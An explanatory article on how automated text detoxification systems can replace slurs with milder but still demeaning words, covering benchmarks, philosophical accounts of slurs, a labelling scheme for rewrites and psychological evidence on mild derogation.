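# Euphemistic substitution in automated text detoxification: when rewriting systems replace slurs with milder demeaning words

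## What automated detoxification does and where milder insults come in

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of an offensive text into an inoffensive one that keeps its meaning and reads fluently. The input is usually one sentence, often from a social media post, and the output is one sentence in the same language. In an example from TextDetox, a research project with data and models for the task in 15 languages, "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!" becomes "What are you doing? Please leave."

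That rewrite drops the insult altogether. Others keep it but make it milder. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) gives an Amharic example in which "you filth", roughly translated, becomes "you are not a good person". The rewrite removes the rude word but still expresses a low opinion of the person. Euphemistic substitution is the replacement of an overt slur or insult with a milder or politer expression that still demeans the same target. When the original is a slur, the replacement still demeans a whole group of people, and a filter that relies on detecting offensive words may well accept it.

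### The three demands on a rewrite

A rewrite has to be inoffensive, mean the same as the original and be fluent. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024*, the page of a public competition in which research teams ran their systems on the same sentences, gives short examples of different ways to do this. One rewrite drops the last three words of "Delete the page and sh\*t up". Another changes "He had steel b\*lls too!" to "he was brave too!" A third replaces the obscenity in "what a chicken cr\*p excuse for a reason" with "bad". The third rewrite still criticizes the excuse, as it should, because a bad excuse is a fair thing to complain about and softening is a fault only when the original expresses contempt for people.

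Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, wrote the demands down formally. Call the input x and the output y. A function σ labels any text toxic or neutral, a function δ gives the similarity in meaning of two texts from 0 to 1, and a function ψ gives the fluency of one text from 0 to 1. A system succeeds on a toxic x when three conditions hold:

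- σ(y) = neutral
- δ(x, y) ≥ t_δ
- ψ(y) ≥ t_ψ

The builder sets the two thresholds, t_δ and t_ψ. Dale and colleagues do not require the meaning to match perfectly because, in their view, removing toxicity inevitably changes part of it. The builder also chooses σ, which in practice is a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is offensive. "Inoffensive" in this definition therefore means "inoffensive according to the classifier", so a milder insult that the classifier labels neutral satisfies the first condition. Benchmarks score the three conditions as style accuracy (STA), similarity (SIM) and fluency (FL), and multiply these scores into a joint score, J.

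Human judges have also used a narrow definition of offence. The annotator instructions in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) reserve the label "toxic" for open aggression and swear words, and explicitly allow covert aggression and sarcasm in a "non-toxic" sentence. They also accept some loss of meaning as unavoidable, so an output that replaces "idiot" with "person" still counts as having the same content.

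Researchers usually class detoxification as text style transfer, which means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. Much of that field applies the content requirement loosely. Dale and colleagues cite a system for turning male into female writing that changed a remark that someone's beard made him look like a Viking into one about hair and a mermaid. Detoxification is stricter, and *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) says that facts, intent and requests should all survive the rewrite. The task also differs from preventing a language model from producing toxic text. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) points out that any non-toxic continuation is acceptable there, whereas a rewriting system has to preserve the meaning of an existing sentence.

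### Where people use it or propose to

The oldest proposed use of automated detoxification is to offer someone a calmer version of an angry comment before they post it, and let them decide whether to use it. Nextdoor, the neighbourhood network, announced a test of an assistant that would suggest kinder wordings for comments that looked unkind in *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023). Dale and colleagues held that the technology should only suggest edits to people's messages, and never change them without consent.

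Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) introduced a feature that automatically rewrites messages in the gaming platform's chat in real time. The platform had previously replaced forbidden text with hash signs, so teammates had to guess what the message said. Now "Hurry tf up!" might appear as "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat is notified that the system has rephrased the message. At launch the feature dealt mainly with profanity, which is the easy case because "tf" only adds force to the request. The sender still faces the usual penalties for repeated swearing. Rewriting other people's words has drawbacks even when the result is clean. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a description of one team's competition entry, warns that excessive intervention can look like censorship and can strip a message of its purpose.

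Moderation is another proposed setting. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) lists helping human moderators, suggesting changes as people write, and editing model-generated text. This last use includes chatbots, since a company can pass its chatbot's answers through a detoxifier before customers see them. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) also mention customer support and a video service that rewrites abusive dialogue so that children can watch. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites whole datasets, replacing each toxic text with a version that is supposed to keep its content.

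These settings differ in whether anyone checks the rewrite before it takes effect. A person who gets a suggestion can notice that "undesirables" is hardly kinder than the word it replaced. In live chat, or in a dataset of many thousands of sentences, probably nobody reads the rewrites before they are used.

### Slurs, pejoratives and polite words for them

A slur is a word that derogates people for belonging to a group, such as "r\*tard" for people with an intellectual disability. A pejorative is any word that expresses contempt or a low opinion, whether or not it names a group. "Jerk" is a pejorative but not a slur, because jerks are not a social group. The neutral counterpart of a slur refers to the same group without the contempt, as "people with an intellectual disability" does here. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what exactly a slur adds to its neutral counterpart.

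A euphemism is a mild expression used in place of a blunt one, such as "passed away" for "died". Most euphemisms are harmless, but those that replace insults are a problem for detoxification because the milder wording can still insult the same people in the same way.

Explicit toxicity is offence carried by recognisable slurs, insults or obscenities, as in "Delete the page and sh\*t up". Implicit toxicity is offence carried by what a text says or implies, without any such word. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), which classifies the ways language stereotypes, demeans or erases groups, includes the pattern "[Social group] are riddled with disease", in which no individual word is offensive. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, implicit hate speech often works through stereotypes and sarcasm, can do as much damage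 as explicit hate speech, and frequently escapes detection because it lacks offensive keywords.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) distinguishes words that are derogatory in themselves from statements that demean people because of their identity. A sentence can contain both, as in the paper's example: "That [slur] always causes trouble, like the rest of them." Replacing the slur with "man" removes the offensive word, but "like the rest of them" still condemns a whole group. A word list would miss this, and it would also wrongly flag slurs that some communities have reclaimed and use among themselves without contempt.

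PAN uses the word "implicit" differently from the definitions above, which can mislead readers. It says that its 2024 competition covers only explicit toxicity, meaning rude or obscene words around some meaningful neutral content. The implicit kinds it leaves out include sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hate towards a group "where no neutral content can be found". Such hate may use very explicit wording, but PAN counts it as implicit because nothing worth keeping remains once the offence is removed. The definitions above instead classify sentences by what carries the offence.

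### A running example

The following sentences are invented. The mark [slur] stands for a slur against immigrants.

- Source: "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s."
- Rewrite A: "The new tenants are lazy undesirables."
- Rewrite B: "The new tenants are lazy immigrants."
- Rewrite C: "The new tenants skip their share of the cleaning."

Rewrite A is a plain case of euphemistic substitution. "Undesirables" could appear in a newspaper and names no ethnic or national group, but it is a pejorative. In this sentence it refers to the same people as the slur did and marks them as an unwanted type of person.

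Rewrite B replaces the slur with its neutral counterpart, "immigrants". The word expresses no contempt by itself and would be unobjectionable in "the new tenants are immigrants". But the tenants' origin has no bearing on whether they are lazy, so when "immigrants" appears next to "lazy", a reader will look for a reason why the writer mentioned their origin and find one in the stereotype of the lazy immigrant. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* describes a similar pattern, the caricature of an individual as a member of a social group, and classifies it as stereotyping whether or not a slur occurs.

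Rewrite C criticises the tenants' conduct. The tenants can dispute the complaint, a landlord can check it, and it would be the same whoever the tenants were. But rewrite C is also a guess, because the source doesn't mention cleaning. It is faithful only if the author used the slur to express annoyance about the cleaning. Otherwise, the system has invented a complaint and attributed it to the author.

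Deleting the slur would give "The new tenants are lazy", which is still rude but doesn't mention the tenants' origin. Researchers in the field generally disapprove of deletion, though. Dementieva and colleagues told the people who wrote reference rewrites for the 2025 competition to rephrase wherever possible and to delete only as a last resort. A writer following that advice here would look for another noun to replace the slur, and might choose one like "undesirables".

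### When the contempt is part of the meaning

A detoxification system must keep the meaning of a sentence, but contempt may be part of that meaning. Removing the obscenity from "Hurry tf up!" leaves the request intact. The sentence about the tenants may contain a complaint or only the writer's opinion of immigrants, and the wording alone doesn't show which. If the opinion is the message, any rewrite will still be demeaning unless it changes what the writer meant. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes the task as separating toxic from non-toxic meaning and changing only the toxic part, which assumes that the two can be separated. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) acknowledges that while a rude text with a harmless message can be made neutral, a text whose message is itself toxic can hardly be paraphrased without changing that message. A milder insult can seem like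 a solution because it keeps most of the meaning and removes most of the offensive wording.

People who build datasets often find sentences that can't be detoxified, and they discard most of them. Dementieva and colleagues report that, for the French part of the 2025 competition, a language model first judged whether each candidate sentence could be detoxified. Among sentences from one large source, it rejected about 22% of those with moderately high toxicity scores and about half of those with the highest. The annotator for Japanese went through 3,488 sentences from an anonymous discussion board to get 600 rewrites, and most of the others were excluded because the whole text was toxic. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), where a language model wrote the paraphrases, the researchers removed texts that the model kept refusing to rephrase, reasoning that they might be meaningless or impossible to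 detoxify.

None of these figures reliably measures how many sentences cannot be detoxified. A model's refusal may reflect its safety training more than the text, and posts on an anonymous board are not typical of ordinary conversation. The figures do show that benchmarks consist largely of sentences that someone thought could be detoxified. A deployed system also receives the other sentences, unless they are filtered out first.

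### Other names for the problem

Searching the literature for "euphemistic substitution" will miss much of the relevant work, which uses other names. Park uses "residual harm" for what is left when a local edit removes an offensive word but keeps the harmful claim, its target or its force. In one of Park's tests, a system told to edit only the marked words turned "You're a f\*\*\*ing waste of space" into "You're a waste of space". When Park's annotators preferred one rewrite to another, they could give "insufficient mitigation" as the reason, meaning that the rejected rewrite had not removed enough of the harm. *Detoxification for LLM* describes cautious methods that "can leave subtle toxicity intact", which other authors would call implicit toxicity. Park calls the opposite failure "over-modification", where a rewrite changes the author's claim or stance more than removing the offence requires.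 Rewrite C is an example if the author never cared about the cleaning.

The terms overlap in meaning, but residual harm is the broadest. It covers the waste-of-space sentence, where the system only deleted a swear word, and rewrite B, where the new word is neutral but the stereotype was already there. Euphemistic substitution is narrower because the system itself has to supply a new demeaning expression, such as "undesirables" in rewrite A.

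## How to tell a repaired sentence from a milder insult

To judge a rewrite, an annotator has to decide what is left of the original offence. An offensive sentence can contain three separate things, and a rewrite may remove one and leave the others:

- The taboo word is a form that people object to hearing or reading, whatever the speaker means by it.
- The contempt is the attitude that the target ranks low as a person.
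- The demeaning claim is what the sentence states or implies about the target, for example that immigrants are lazy.

Breaking a taboo is the shallowest of these sources of offence. Bolinger's *The Pragmatics of Slurs* contrasts a child trying out a swear word at the dinner table with the deep offence of words tied to persecution or discrimination. Words can also express contempt without offending any listener. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* points out that a slur spoken at a Ku Klux Klan rally derogates its targets although nobody present minds. A rewrite that offends no reader and triggers no filter may therefore still be contemptuous.

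The table applies the distinction to the running example, "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s."

| Rewrite | Taboo word | Contempt | Demeaning claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "lazy undesirables" | removed | kept | kept, though it no longer names immigrants |
| B: "lazy immigrants" | removed | removed from the noun | kept |
| C: "skip their share of the cleaning" | removed | removed | removed, and a new complaint added |

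All three rewrites would pass a check for taboo words. The entry for contempt in rewrite B is the least certain because it depends on what made the slur contemptuous, which philosophers of language disagree about.

### What makes a slur contemptuous

#### Contempt as part of the meaning

Hom (2008), in *The Semantics of Racial Epithets*, argued that a slur expresses a complex property, which the practices and stereotypes of a racist institution determine. Calling someone a [slur] amounts to a claim of this form:

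*x* ought to be subject to practices p₁, …, pₙ because of having traits d₁, …, dₙ, all because of belonging to group G.

For the invented slur in the running example, the practices might include refusing to rent homes to people, and the traits might include laziness. Nobody ought to suffer discrimination because of their race, so on Hom's view nobody fits the description, and calling someone a racial slur is always false.

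If Hom is right, replacing the slur with "immigrants" changes the meaning of the sentence, from a false claim to one that may be true. "Undesirables" is closer to the original meaning because it keeps the idea that these people ought to be kept out. Any polite phrase that implied the same practices and stereotypes would mean the same thing as the slur.

The main difficulty for this view is negation. Hom (2026) discusses sentences such as "Baldwin is not an n\*" and "Is Baldwin an n\*?", which offend even though the speaker hasn't called Baldwin anything. If the contempt were ordinary content, "not" should cancel it. Hom replies that these sentences offend because they suggest that the word does apply to some people. The reply is plausible for milder words too. Someone who writes "The new tenants are not undesirables" defends the tenants but accepts that other people are undesirables, so an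 annotator shouldn't pass a word just because it is negated.

#### Contempt as an attitude or a perspective

Jeshion (2014) argues in *Slurs, Dehumanization, and the Expression of Contempt* that a speaker who uses a slur expresses contempt without asserting it, much as "Hooray!" expresses joy without stating "I am happy". This explains why negation does not remove the contempt. In *Loaded Words and Expressive Words*, Jeshion (2017) contrasts this view with the philosopher Kent Bach's proposal that a slur means roughly "member of the group, and therefore contemptible".

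Jeshion distinguishes three components in a slur: it picks out a group, expresses contempt for people because they belong to it, and presents their membership as central to who they are. A neutral name can do all three if the speaker says it in a contemptuous tone or puts a word like "dirty" or "goddamn" in front of it. Tone of voice is absent in writing but such words aren't, so an annotator has to judge "lazy immigrants" as a phrase and can't clear it by looking up "immigrants". Contempt can also take gentler forms. Jeshion (2016), in *Slur Creation, Bigotry Formation*, lists pity and condescension alongside hatred and disgust among the emotions that express it.

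Slurs for the same group differ in how they offend, which is an objection to the view that they all express the same contempt. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, complains that theorists say little about these differences except that some words are more intense than others. Jeshion replies that the meaning of slurs explains only what they have in common, and that context and stereotypes add further offence. If Jeshion is right, a drop in offensiveness is weak evidence that a rewrite has removed the contempt, because the substitute may have lost only the offence that context and stereotypes added.

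Camp (2013) argues in *Slurring Perspectives* that the problem with a slur is the perspective it conveys, an overall way of thinking about a group that listeners find hard to dislodge even when they want to resist it. On this view, a substitute fails if it invites readers to think about the group in the same way, as Rewrite B does through the stereotype of the lazy immigrant.

Stojnić and Lepore (2026) reject all accounts that give slurs a pejorative content. According to Jeshion (2026), they argue that no single content matches the pattern of slurs' offensiveness. This objection is weaker against Camp's account than against Hom's, because a perspective is open-ended and need not be a fixed list of beliefs. But that openness makes Camp's account harder to apply, since two careful annotators could disagree about whether a word like "undesirables" still conveys the slur's perspective.

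#### Offence as the breach of a prohibition

In 2013 the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that slurs offend because people have prohibited them, regardless of what they mean. As Bolinger describes this account, someone who breaks the prohibition shows flagrant disregard for the wishes of the targeted group.

Anderson and Lepore's prohibition account is the only main account on which rewrite A would succeed, because nobody has prohibited "undesirables". Camp objected that prohibition alone doesn't distinguish slurs from ordinary profanity, which polite speech also excludes. Anderson and Lepore can answer that the ban on swear words doesn't come from a targeted group. But this doesn't address the more basic worry that people usually ban a slur because something was already wrong with it.

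Lepore has since abandoned the account, and argues in *Inflammatory Language* that a slur's sting comes from neither its meaning nor a taboo. Stone (2026) describes the replacement that Lepore developed with Stojnić, in which the negative associations depend on "articulations", the systematic ways people realise a word in speech or writing. This might explain why asterisks soften a slur. But they don't change what the sentence claims about anyone, so a system that only masks letters leaves both the contempt and the claim in place.

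#### Offence as a signal sent by the choice of word

Bolinger starts from the fact that a speaker usually has a choice. Suppose that:

- *a* is a word for a group that people associate with some attitude φ,
- *b* is a word for the same group without that association,
- the whole language community knows this, including the speaker, and
- nothing forces the speaker to use *a*.

Choosing *a* over *b* then signals that the speaker shares the attitude φ. The more the word's use is limited to people with that attitude, the stronger the signal. Nunberg also bases the offence on word choice but emphasises affiliation. On his account, a slur is the word that a community of bigots uses for the group, and a speaker who picks it over the usual word sides with that community.

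"Undesirables" also fails on this account, because the writer could have said "immigrants" or "tenants". It sends a weaker signal than the slur because people without a grudge against immigrants use it too, which makes bad intent easier to deny. If a chat system writes "undesirables" in someone's name, that person didn't choose the word and so signalled nothing by it. But Bolinger separates offence that a speaker has warranted from offence that is rational given what the listener knows, and a reader who doesn't know about the system could reasonably take offence at the supposed author.

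For anyone building a detoxifier, the most useful criticism is Falbo's argument, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, that the neutral group name is often not what the speaker should have said instead of the slur. In one example, a man in a pub is asked what Barack Obama is doing now and replies, "That [slur] is on vacation." The natural replacement for "that [slur]" is "he". "That African American is on vacation" would be strange and would probably still offend, though less. When a stranger shouts a slur at a gay couple in the street, the alternative is to say nothing, because "Hey, gay men!" is also an attack.

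A defender of the signal account can reply that the neutral group name only has to be a better choice than the slur, even if a pronoun would be better still. Falbo answers that a listener looking for the natural alternative would stop at the pronoun and never consider the group name. Falbo doesn't regard this answer as decisive, and defenders could probably keep the account by letting any less loaded way of referring to the person count as the alternative. Either way, the rewritten sentence needs no second word for the tenants, because "the new tenants" already identifies them.

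### When a neutral counterpart is missing or doesn't fit

A dictionary that maps each slur to one neutral word would fail because some slurs have no counterpart and others have one that only seems neutral. Falbo cites slurs for poor rural people in the American South, for which "Southerner" is far too broad, and a slur that covers Italians, Portuguese and Spaniards alike. Falbo also reports the philosopher Lauren Ashwell's argument that "promiscuous woman" isn't a neutral equivalent of "sl\*t", because it presupposes a proper number of sexual partners for a woman.

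Speakers also use slurs for only part of a group. "Deandra's a lesbian, but she's not a d\*ke" is insulting but not contradictory, as it would be if the two words meant the same thing. In another of Falbo's examples, a father tells his son he doesn't care that the son is gay but wishes he weren't "such a f\*\*\*ot". Replacing the slur with "gay person" would make the father contradict himself and hide his demand, presumably that his son behave differently.

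Foster, in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*, compares a slur and its supposed counterpart to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy". People apply the two terms to overlapping sets of films, and "chick flick" is more dismissive, but neither is a translation of the other. An annotator therefore has to check a neutral group name in its sentence, just like any other substitute.

### Why polite replacements wear out

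A word that is polite today may not stay polite. In 1974 the linguist Sharon Henderson Taylor described a "euphemism cycle", in which a polite replacement becomes taboo itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the process its better-known name, the euphemism treadmill, and argued in 1994 that a new name takes on people's attitudes towards the thing it names rather than changing them.

The terms for intellectual disability are the standard example. "Moron" and "imbecile" were classifications before they became everyday insults. Doctors changed the diagnosis to "mental retardation", and speakers turned it into the slur "r\*tard". Schools adopted "special needs", and "special" became a playground insult. The US National Institutes of Health switched to "intellectual disability" in 2012, and the Social Security Administration did the same in 2013. A list of safe substitutes from 1970 could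 well have recommended replacing "moron" with "mentally retarded", and a detoxifier still using that list would now insert an offensive term.

Jeshion describes a mechanism, "contempt crystallization", that could drive the treadmill. Speakers say a word for a group with a sneer or in a contemptuous tone. Listeners who share their views copy both the word and the tone, and eventually the word conveys contempt without the tone. Jeshion offers this as a general explanation of how slurs arise, but it could also apply to a word that began as a polite term.

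Bolinger's account suggests a second route, which doesn't require the word's users to change. When some people reject the prevailing attitude to a group, they tend to introduce a new term for its members. As that term spreads, continuing to use the old one begins to suggest an attitude to the group. In American English, "Negro" replaced "colored people" and then gave way to "Black" and "African American". A writer who chose one of the older terms today would signal something that an earlier writer did not.

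Words can also become less offensive. Bolinger notes that "Boche", an old slur for Germans, has lost most of its force through disuse, and that "queer" has been widely reclaimed but can still insult when a homophobe says it. A fixed list will therefore miss words that have become offensive and flag words that no longer are. The list needs a date, a region and someone responsible for revising it.

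Annotators can't rely entirely on their own intuitions. Nunberg points out that most scholars who write about strong slurs neither use them nor know people who do, so their intuitions are guesses about how other people talk. Most annotators are probably in the same position.

### Implicit forms that a rewrite can take

Once the offensive word has gone, any demeaning content that remains is usually implicit and sometimes easy to miss. In *TOXIFRENCH*, Delaval, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 53,622 comments from French online forums and defined toxicity broadly, as anything that can cause distress and make people feel unwelcome, uncomfortable or unsafe. A language model restated each comment, assessed its tone and intent, and identified any implicit type of toxicity before giving a score from 0 to 10. The types include irony and dogwhistles (expressions that seem ordinary to most readers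 but have a hostile meaning for a particular audience). Delaval and colleagues also mention sarcasm, euphemisms and context-dependent insults as typical of French forums.

With the stereotypes and condescension discussed above, this gives a list of implicit forms to look for in a rewrite. The examples are invented:

- Stereotype: "The new tenants are immigrants, so don't expect much work from them."
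- Irony or sarcasm: "The new tenants are exhausting themselves, as their sort always do."
- Dogwhistle: "The new tenants are from the usual places", where the neighbours all know which places the writer means.
- Condescension: "The new tenants do their best, considering."
- Polite endorsement: "I would respectfully favour a building without immigrants."

The last form can be worse than a slur. Bolinger imagines a polite racist who never uses slurs but openly approves of a group's oppression. Saying this plainly removes some of the doubt that a slur leaves about which hostile attitudes the speaker holds.

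### Six labels for a rewrite

The following scheme sorts rewrites by what remains of the offence. The waste-of-space sentence comes from Park's test, and the other examples are invented.

| Label | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Swear word dropped, insult kept | "You're a f\*\*\*ing waste of space." | "You're a waste of space." |
| Slur replaced by a milder pejorative | "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s." | "The new tenants are lazy undesirables." |
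| Slur replaced by a neutral group name, stereotype kept | "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s." | "The new tenants are lazy immigrants." |
| Crude word replaced by a formal one, demeaning act kept | "My manager is a r\*tard." | "My manager has an intellectual disability." |
| Insult recast as pity or condescension | "Those r\*tards can't even queue." | "One can't expect those poor souls to manage a queue." |
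| Genuine repair | "Tell those [slur]s upstairs to turn the f\*\*\*ing music down." | "Please ask the people upstairs to turn the music down." |

The sentence about the manager shows that formal vocabulary can leave an insult in place. "Intellectual disability" is the right term for a disability, but the writer isn't describing one. Both the source and the rewrite use disabled people as a standard of stupidity. A repair would have to say what the manager did wrong, if the context shows it.

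The milder pejorative, the formal insult and the pitying version are euphemistic substitutions, while the waste-of-space sentence and "lazy immigrants" are other kinds of residual harm. The difference matters when repairing the system, because choosing better substitutes would not fix a sentence from which the system only deleted a swear word.

### Questions that assign a label

Before using the questions, an annotator needs to separate contempt from criticism. Contempt ranks someone low as a person, while criticism finds fault with something they did. One test is whether facts about the person's conduct could prove the remark wrong. A landlord's records could refute "they never pay on time", which makes it criticism, but no record could refute "they are undesirables".

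The annotator reads the source and the rewrite side by side, notes whom the source demeans, and stops at the first "yes":

1. Did the system remove only swearing or emphasis, and leave words that express contempt for a person or group? If yes, the label is "swear word dropped, insult kept".
2. Does the rewrite express pity for the target, or talk down to them? If yes, it is "insult recast as pity or condescension".
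3. Does a word that the system added express contempt by itself? To test this, put it in a bare sentence, such as "Our neighbours are undesirables". If yes, it is "slur replaced by a milder pejorative", a label that also covers replacements for insults that aren't slurs.
4. Does the rewrite name a group and attribute a fault to its members, or to someone as a member? If yes, it is "neutral group name, stereotype kept".
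5. Does the rewrite still insult, shame or threaten the target, although every word in it is neutral or formal? If yes, it is "demeaning act kept".

If every answer is "no", the rewrite is a repair. The order of the questions matters because a sentence can fit several labels. "Those poor undesirables", for instance, is both pitying and pejorative, so without a fixed order two annotators who understood it the same way could record different labels.

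Rewrite A gets its label at the third question because "Our neighbours are undesirables" is contemptuous on its own. "Our neighbours are immigrants" is not, so rewrite B goes on to the fourth question, where "lazy" counts as the separate fault. The sentence about the manager attributes no separate fault to disabled people, so it reaches the fifth question, as a sarcastic rewrite usually will. The third question should catch a dogwhistle, but only if the annotator knows the code.

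Rewrite C passes all five questions even though the system may have invented the cleaning complaint. Annotators should therefore mark over-modification separately. Otherwise, a system would score well by replacing every insult with a harmless complaint that nobody made.

### Two borderline cases

Harsh criticism is easy to mistake for a milder insult. Suppose a system rewrites the invented comment "The minister is a f\*\*\*ing clown who lied about hospital waiting times" as "The minister is incompetent and lied about hospital waiting times." This is a repair, because calling a minister incompetent is a judgement on how they do their job, and their record could refute it. The accusation of lying is more serious, but it can also be checked. The rewrite can still look like a failure under the bare-sentence test, since "Our neighbours are incompetent" is unkind. A cautious annotator might also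 add the over-modification mark because "incompetent" is more specific than "clown".

Another system produces "The poor minister was rather out of their depth with the hospital waiting times." This rewrite is worse, although it is much more polite and an annotator who judged by tone alone would have preferred it. It is condescending to the minister, so it gets the label for pity or condescension, and it drops the accusation of lying, which was the main point of the comment.

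The other case concerns political opinions about a group. Delaval and colleagues report that their annotators repeatedly struggled to decide whether an opinion they found offensive, such as a stance on immigration, was toxic or "simply a viewpoint I reject". Suppose that "Stop letting these [slur]s in, there aren't enough flats as it is" becomes "Stop admitting immigrants, there aren't enough flats as it is." The group name is necessary because the sentence is about immigration policy. The reason given, a shortage of flats, would apply equally to newcomers from the next town and doesn't blame immigrants. By the questions above, this is a repair, whatever the annotator thinks of the policy. If the reason had been "they ruin every building they live in", the label would be "neutral group name, stereotype kept".

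Annotators will still disagree on some sentences. In a check on 500 comments, the main annotator for the French collection chose a "maybe" answer in nearly 10% of cases, and a second annotator agreed with the first about 90% of the time. They only had to decide whether a comment was toxic. Choosing among six labels is harder, so a project using this scheme should expect lower agreement, let annotators mark a label as uncertain, and have a second person read the uncertain cases.

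## Whether a milder insult is an acceptable result

Someone who has labelled a rewrite as a milder insult still has to decide whether to use it. Most detoxification projects aim for an inoffensive sentence, so "lazy undesirables" fails. It might count as progress for projects that aim only for a less hateful sentence. The right standard depends partly on how mild insults affect people and partly on who will appear to be speaking when the rewrite is published.

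### The case against accepting it

The most direct objection is that the targets gain little, because the rewrite still demeans them. This objection would be much weaker if mild derogation did far less damage than overt derogation. *Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis, examined a related question. It pooled 90 effect sizes from earlier studies on how subtle and overt discrimination relate to people's psychological health, physical health and work. Both forms were associated with bad outcomes, to a similar degree.

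The meta-analysis covers subtle discrimination between people in general, not just written insults, and its results are correlations. *Workplace discrimination* (2018), a later meta-analysis, found that the links between discrimination and health became substantially weaker after controlling for negative affectivity, the general tendency to feel bad. That tendency may lead some people to report both more discrimination and worse health. Jones and colleagues still give good reason not to assume that subtle derogation is harmless, but builders can't use their figures to estimate how much a reader gains when software replaces a slur with "undesirables".

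A milder insult may also reach more people, because filters are less likely to catch it. But Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), who built a system that makes hateful posts milder, argued in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization* that milder posts attract less attention. To test this, they trained a model on Reddit data to predict a post's comment count from features of its text, such as readability and emotional tone. They applied the model to hateful posts and their milder versions, in ten random samples of 300 pairs, and it predicted significantly fewer comments for the milder versions.

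Lower engagement with the milder versions is a forecast, since nobody posted them to test it. Even if the forecast is right, the milder versions could be read more often in total if more of them stay up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter removes 90% of posts containing slurs but only 10% of the milder versions, and that a surviving post gets 100 readers with the slur and 60 without it. Out of 1,000 posts of each kind, those with slurs would be read 100 × 100 = 10,000 times, and the milder ones 900 × 60 = 54,000 times.

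### How mild words make harm easier to accept

Another objection is that polite wording makes a demeaning claim respectable. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) gives the best-known account of how this could happen. It argues that moral standards restrain people only when activated, and that people have several ways of keeping them inactive. One is euphemistic labelling, or giving harmful conduct a mild name. Soldiers say they "waste" people rather than kill them, and dead civilians are called "collateral damage". The mild name makes the act seem respectable and lets the people who do it feel less responsible. In laboratory studies, people behaved more aggressively when an assault had a sanitised name than when it was called aggression.

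A hypothetical landlord who would be ashamed to say "I don't let to [slur]s" might comfortably say "I try to keep out undesirables". This example stretches the theory a little, because euphemistic labelling mainly concerns names for actions rather than people. Bandura treats denying people's humanity as a separate mechanism, dehumanisation. A milder insult could plausibly combine the two, since it keeps a low view of the target and expresses it in a word people can use without embarrassment.

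Experiments support the part about actions. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) gave 1,906 US residents descriptions of what someone had done and changed single terms, such as "torture" to "enhanced interrogation". Participants judged the actions more favourably under the agreeable term. More detail about the action reduced the effect without eliminating it. Participants also regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful and rated people who used them as more trustworthy and moral than liars. Walker and colleagues concluded that a speaker can sway opinion this way with little damage to their reputation. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* reports a similar result for businesses. Different participants read different wordings of six scenarios, and euphemisms made unethical company practices more acceptable.

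These experiments changed the names of actions, not groups. They show that a mild word can probably make whatever it describes seem more acceptable, but they didn't test whether "undesirables" makes hostility to immigrants more acceptable than a slur does. A slur might put readers off the writer's view, or it might signal that the view is normal. The finding about detail is still useful to people who build rewriting systems, because it suggests that a loaded word influences readers less when the sentence says what someone actually did.

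*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* warns in a footnote that euphemisms can carry dehumanising ideas into everyday speech and gradually normalise hatred, but it defends PAN's exclusion of implicit toxicity as a way of starting with a manageable problem. This exclusion is reasonable for a competition, but it becomes a problem when someone deploys the resulting system on posts where subtle toxicity is common, or when the system itself produces subtle toxicity.

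### What removing the slur achieves

Changing the word does have some effect. *Not “just words”* (Fasoli, Paladino and colleagues, 2015) compared how heterosexual participants were affected by a slur for gay men, a neutral label such as "gay", and a general insult unrelated to sexual orientation. Earlier research had found the Italian general insult as offensive as the Italian slurs.

In Italy, 93 participants did a word-association task that included one of these words. From a list of 20 other words, they then chose those they associated with gay men and those they associated with heterosexuals. Half of the list related to humans, such as "citizen" and "person", and half to animals, such as "herd" and "paw". In Australia, 60 participants did a similar task after the word flashed on a screen for 13 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. They also set out two chairs for a conversation with a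 gay student, and the researchers measured the distance between the chairs.

| Measure | After the slur | After the neutral label | After the general insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: share of human-related words for gay men | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Australia: share of human-related words for gay men | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Australia: distance between chairs | 108 cm | 100 cm | 98 cm |

The Australian shares are lower because the researchers counted positive and negative words separately. In both countries, participants chose significantly fewer human-related words for gay men after the slur than after either of the other words. The result for the chairs is weaker because, although participants sat significantly further away after the slur than after the general insult, the difference between the slur and the neutral label could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The two measures were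 also not strongly related.

This is evidence that a detoxifier should replace a slur with its neutral counterpart, at least when the rest of the sentence is harmless. Participants saw single words, so the experiments provide little evidence about phrases such as "lazy immigrants".

The experiments by Fasoli and colleagues don't support replacing a slur with a milder insult, because they didn't test one. If anything, their result for a general insult is evidence against the replacement. That insult was about as offensive as the slur but had none of the slur's effect on how human gay men seemed, so offensiveness alone can't have caused the effect. Fasoli and colleagues attribute it to the way the slur presents gay men as deviant. A word like "undesirables" also presents people as deviant, though it may be much less offensive. An experiment comparing a slur, a milder demeaning word and a neutral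 label for the same group would show whether the milder word has the same effect as the slur.

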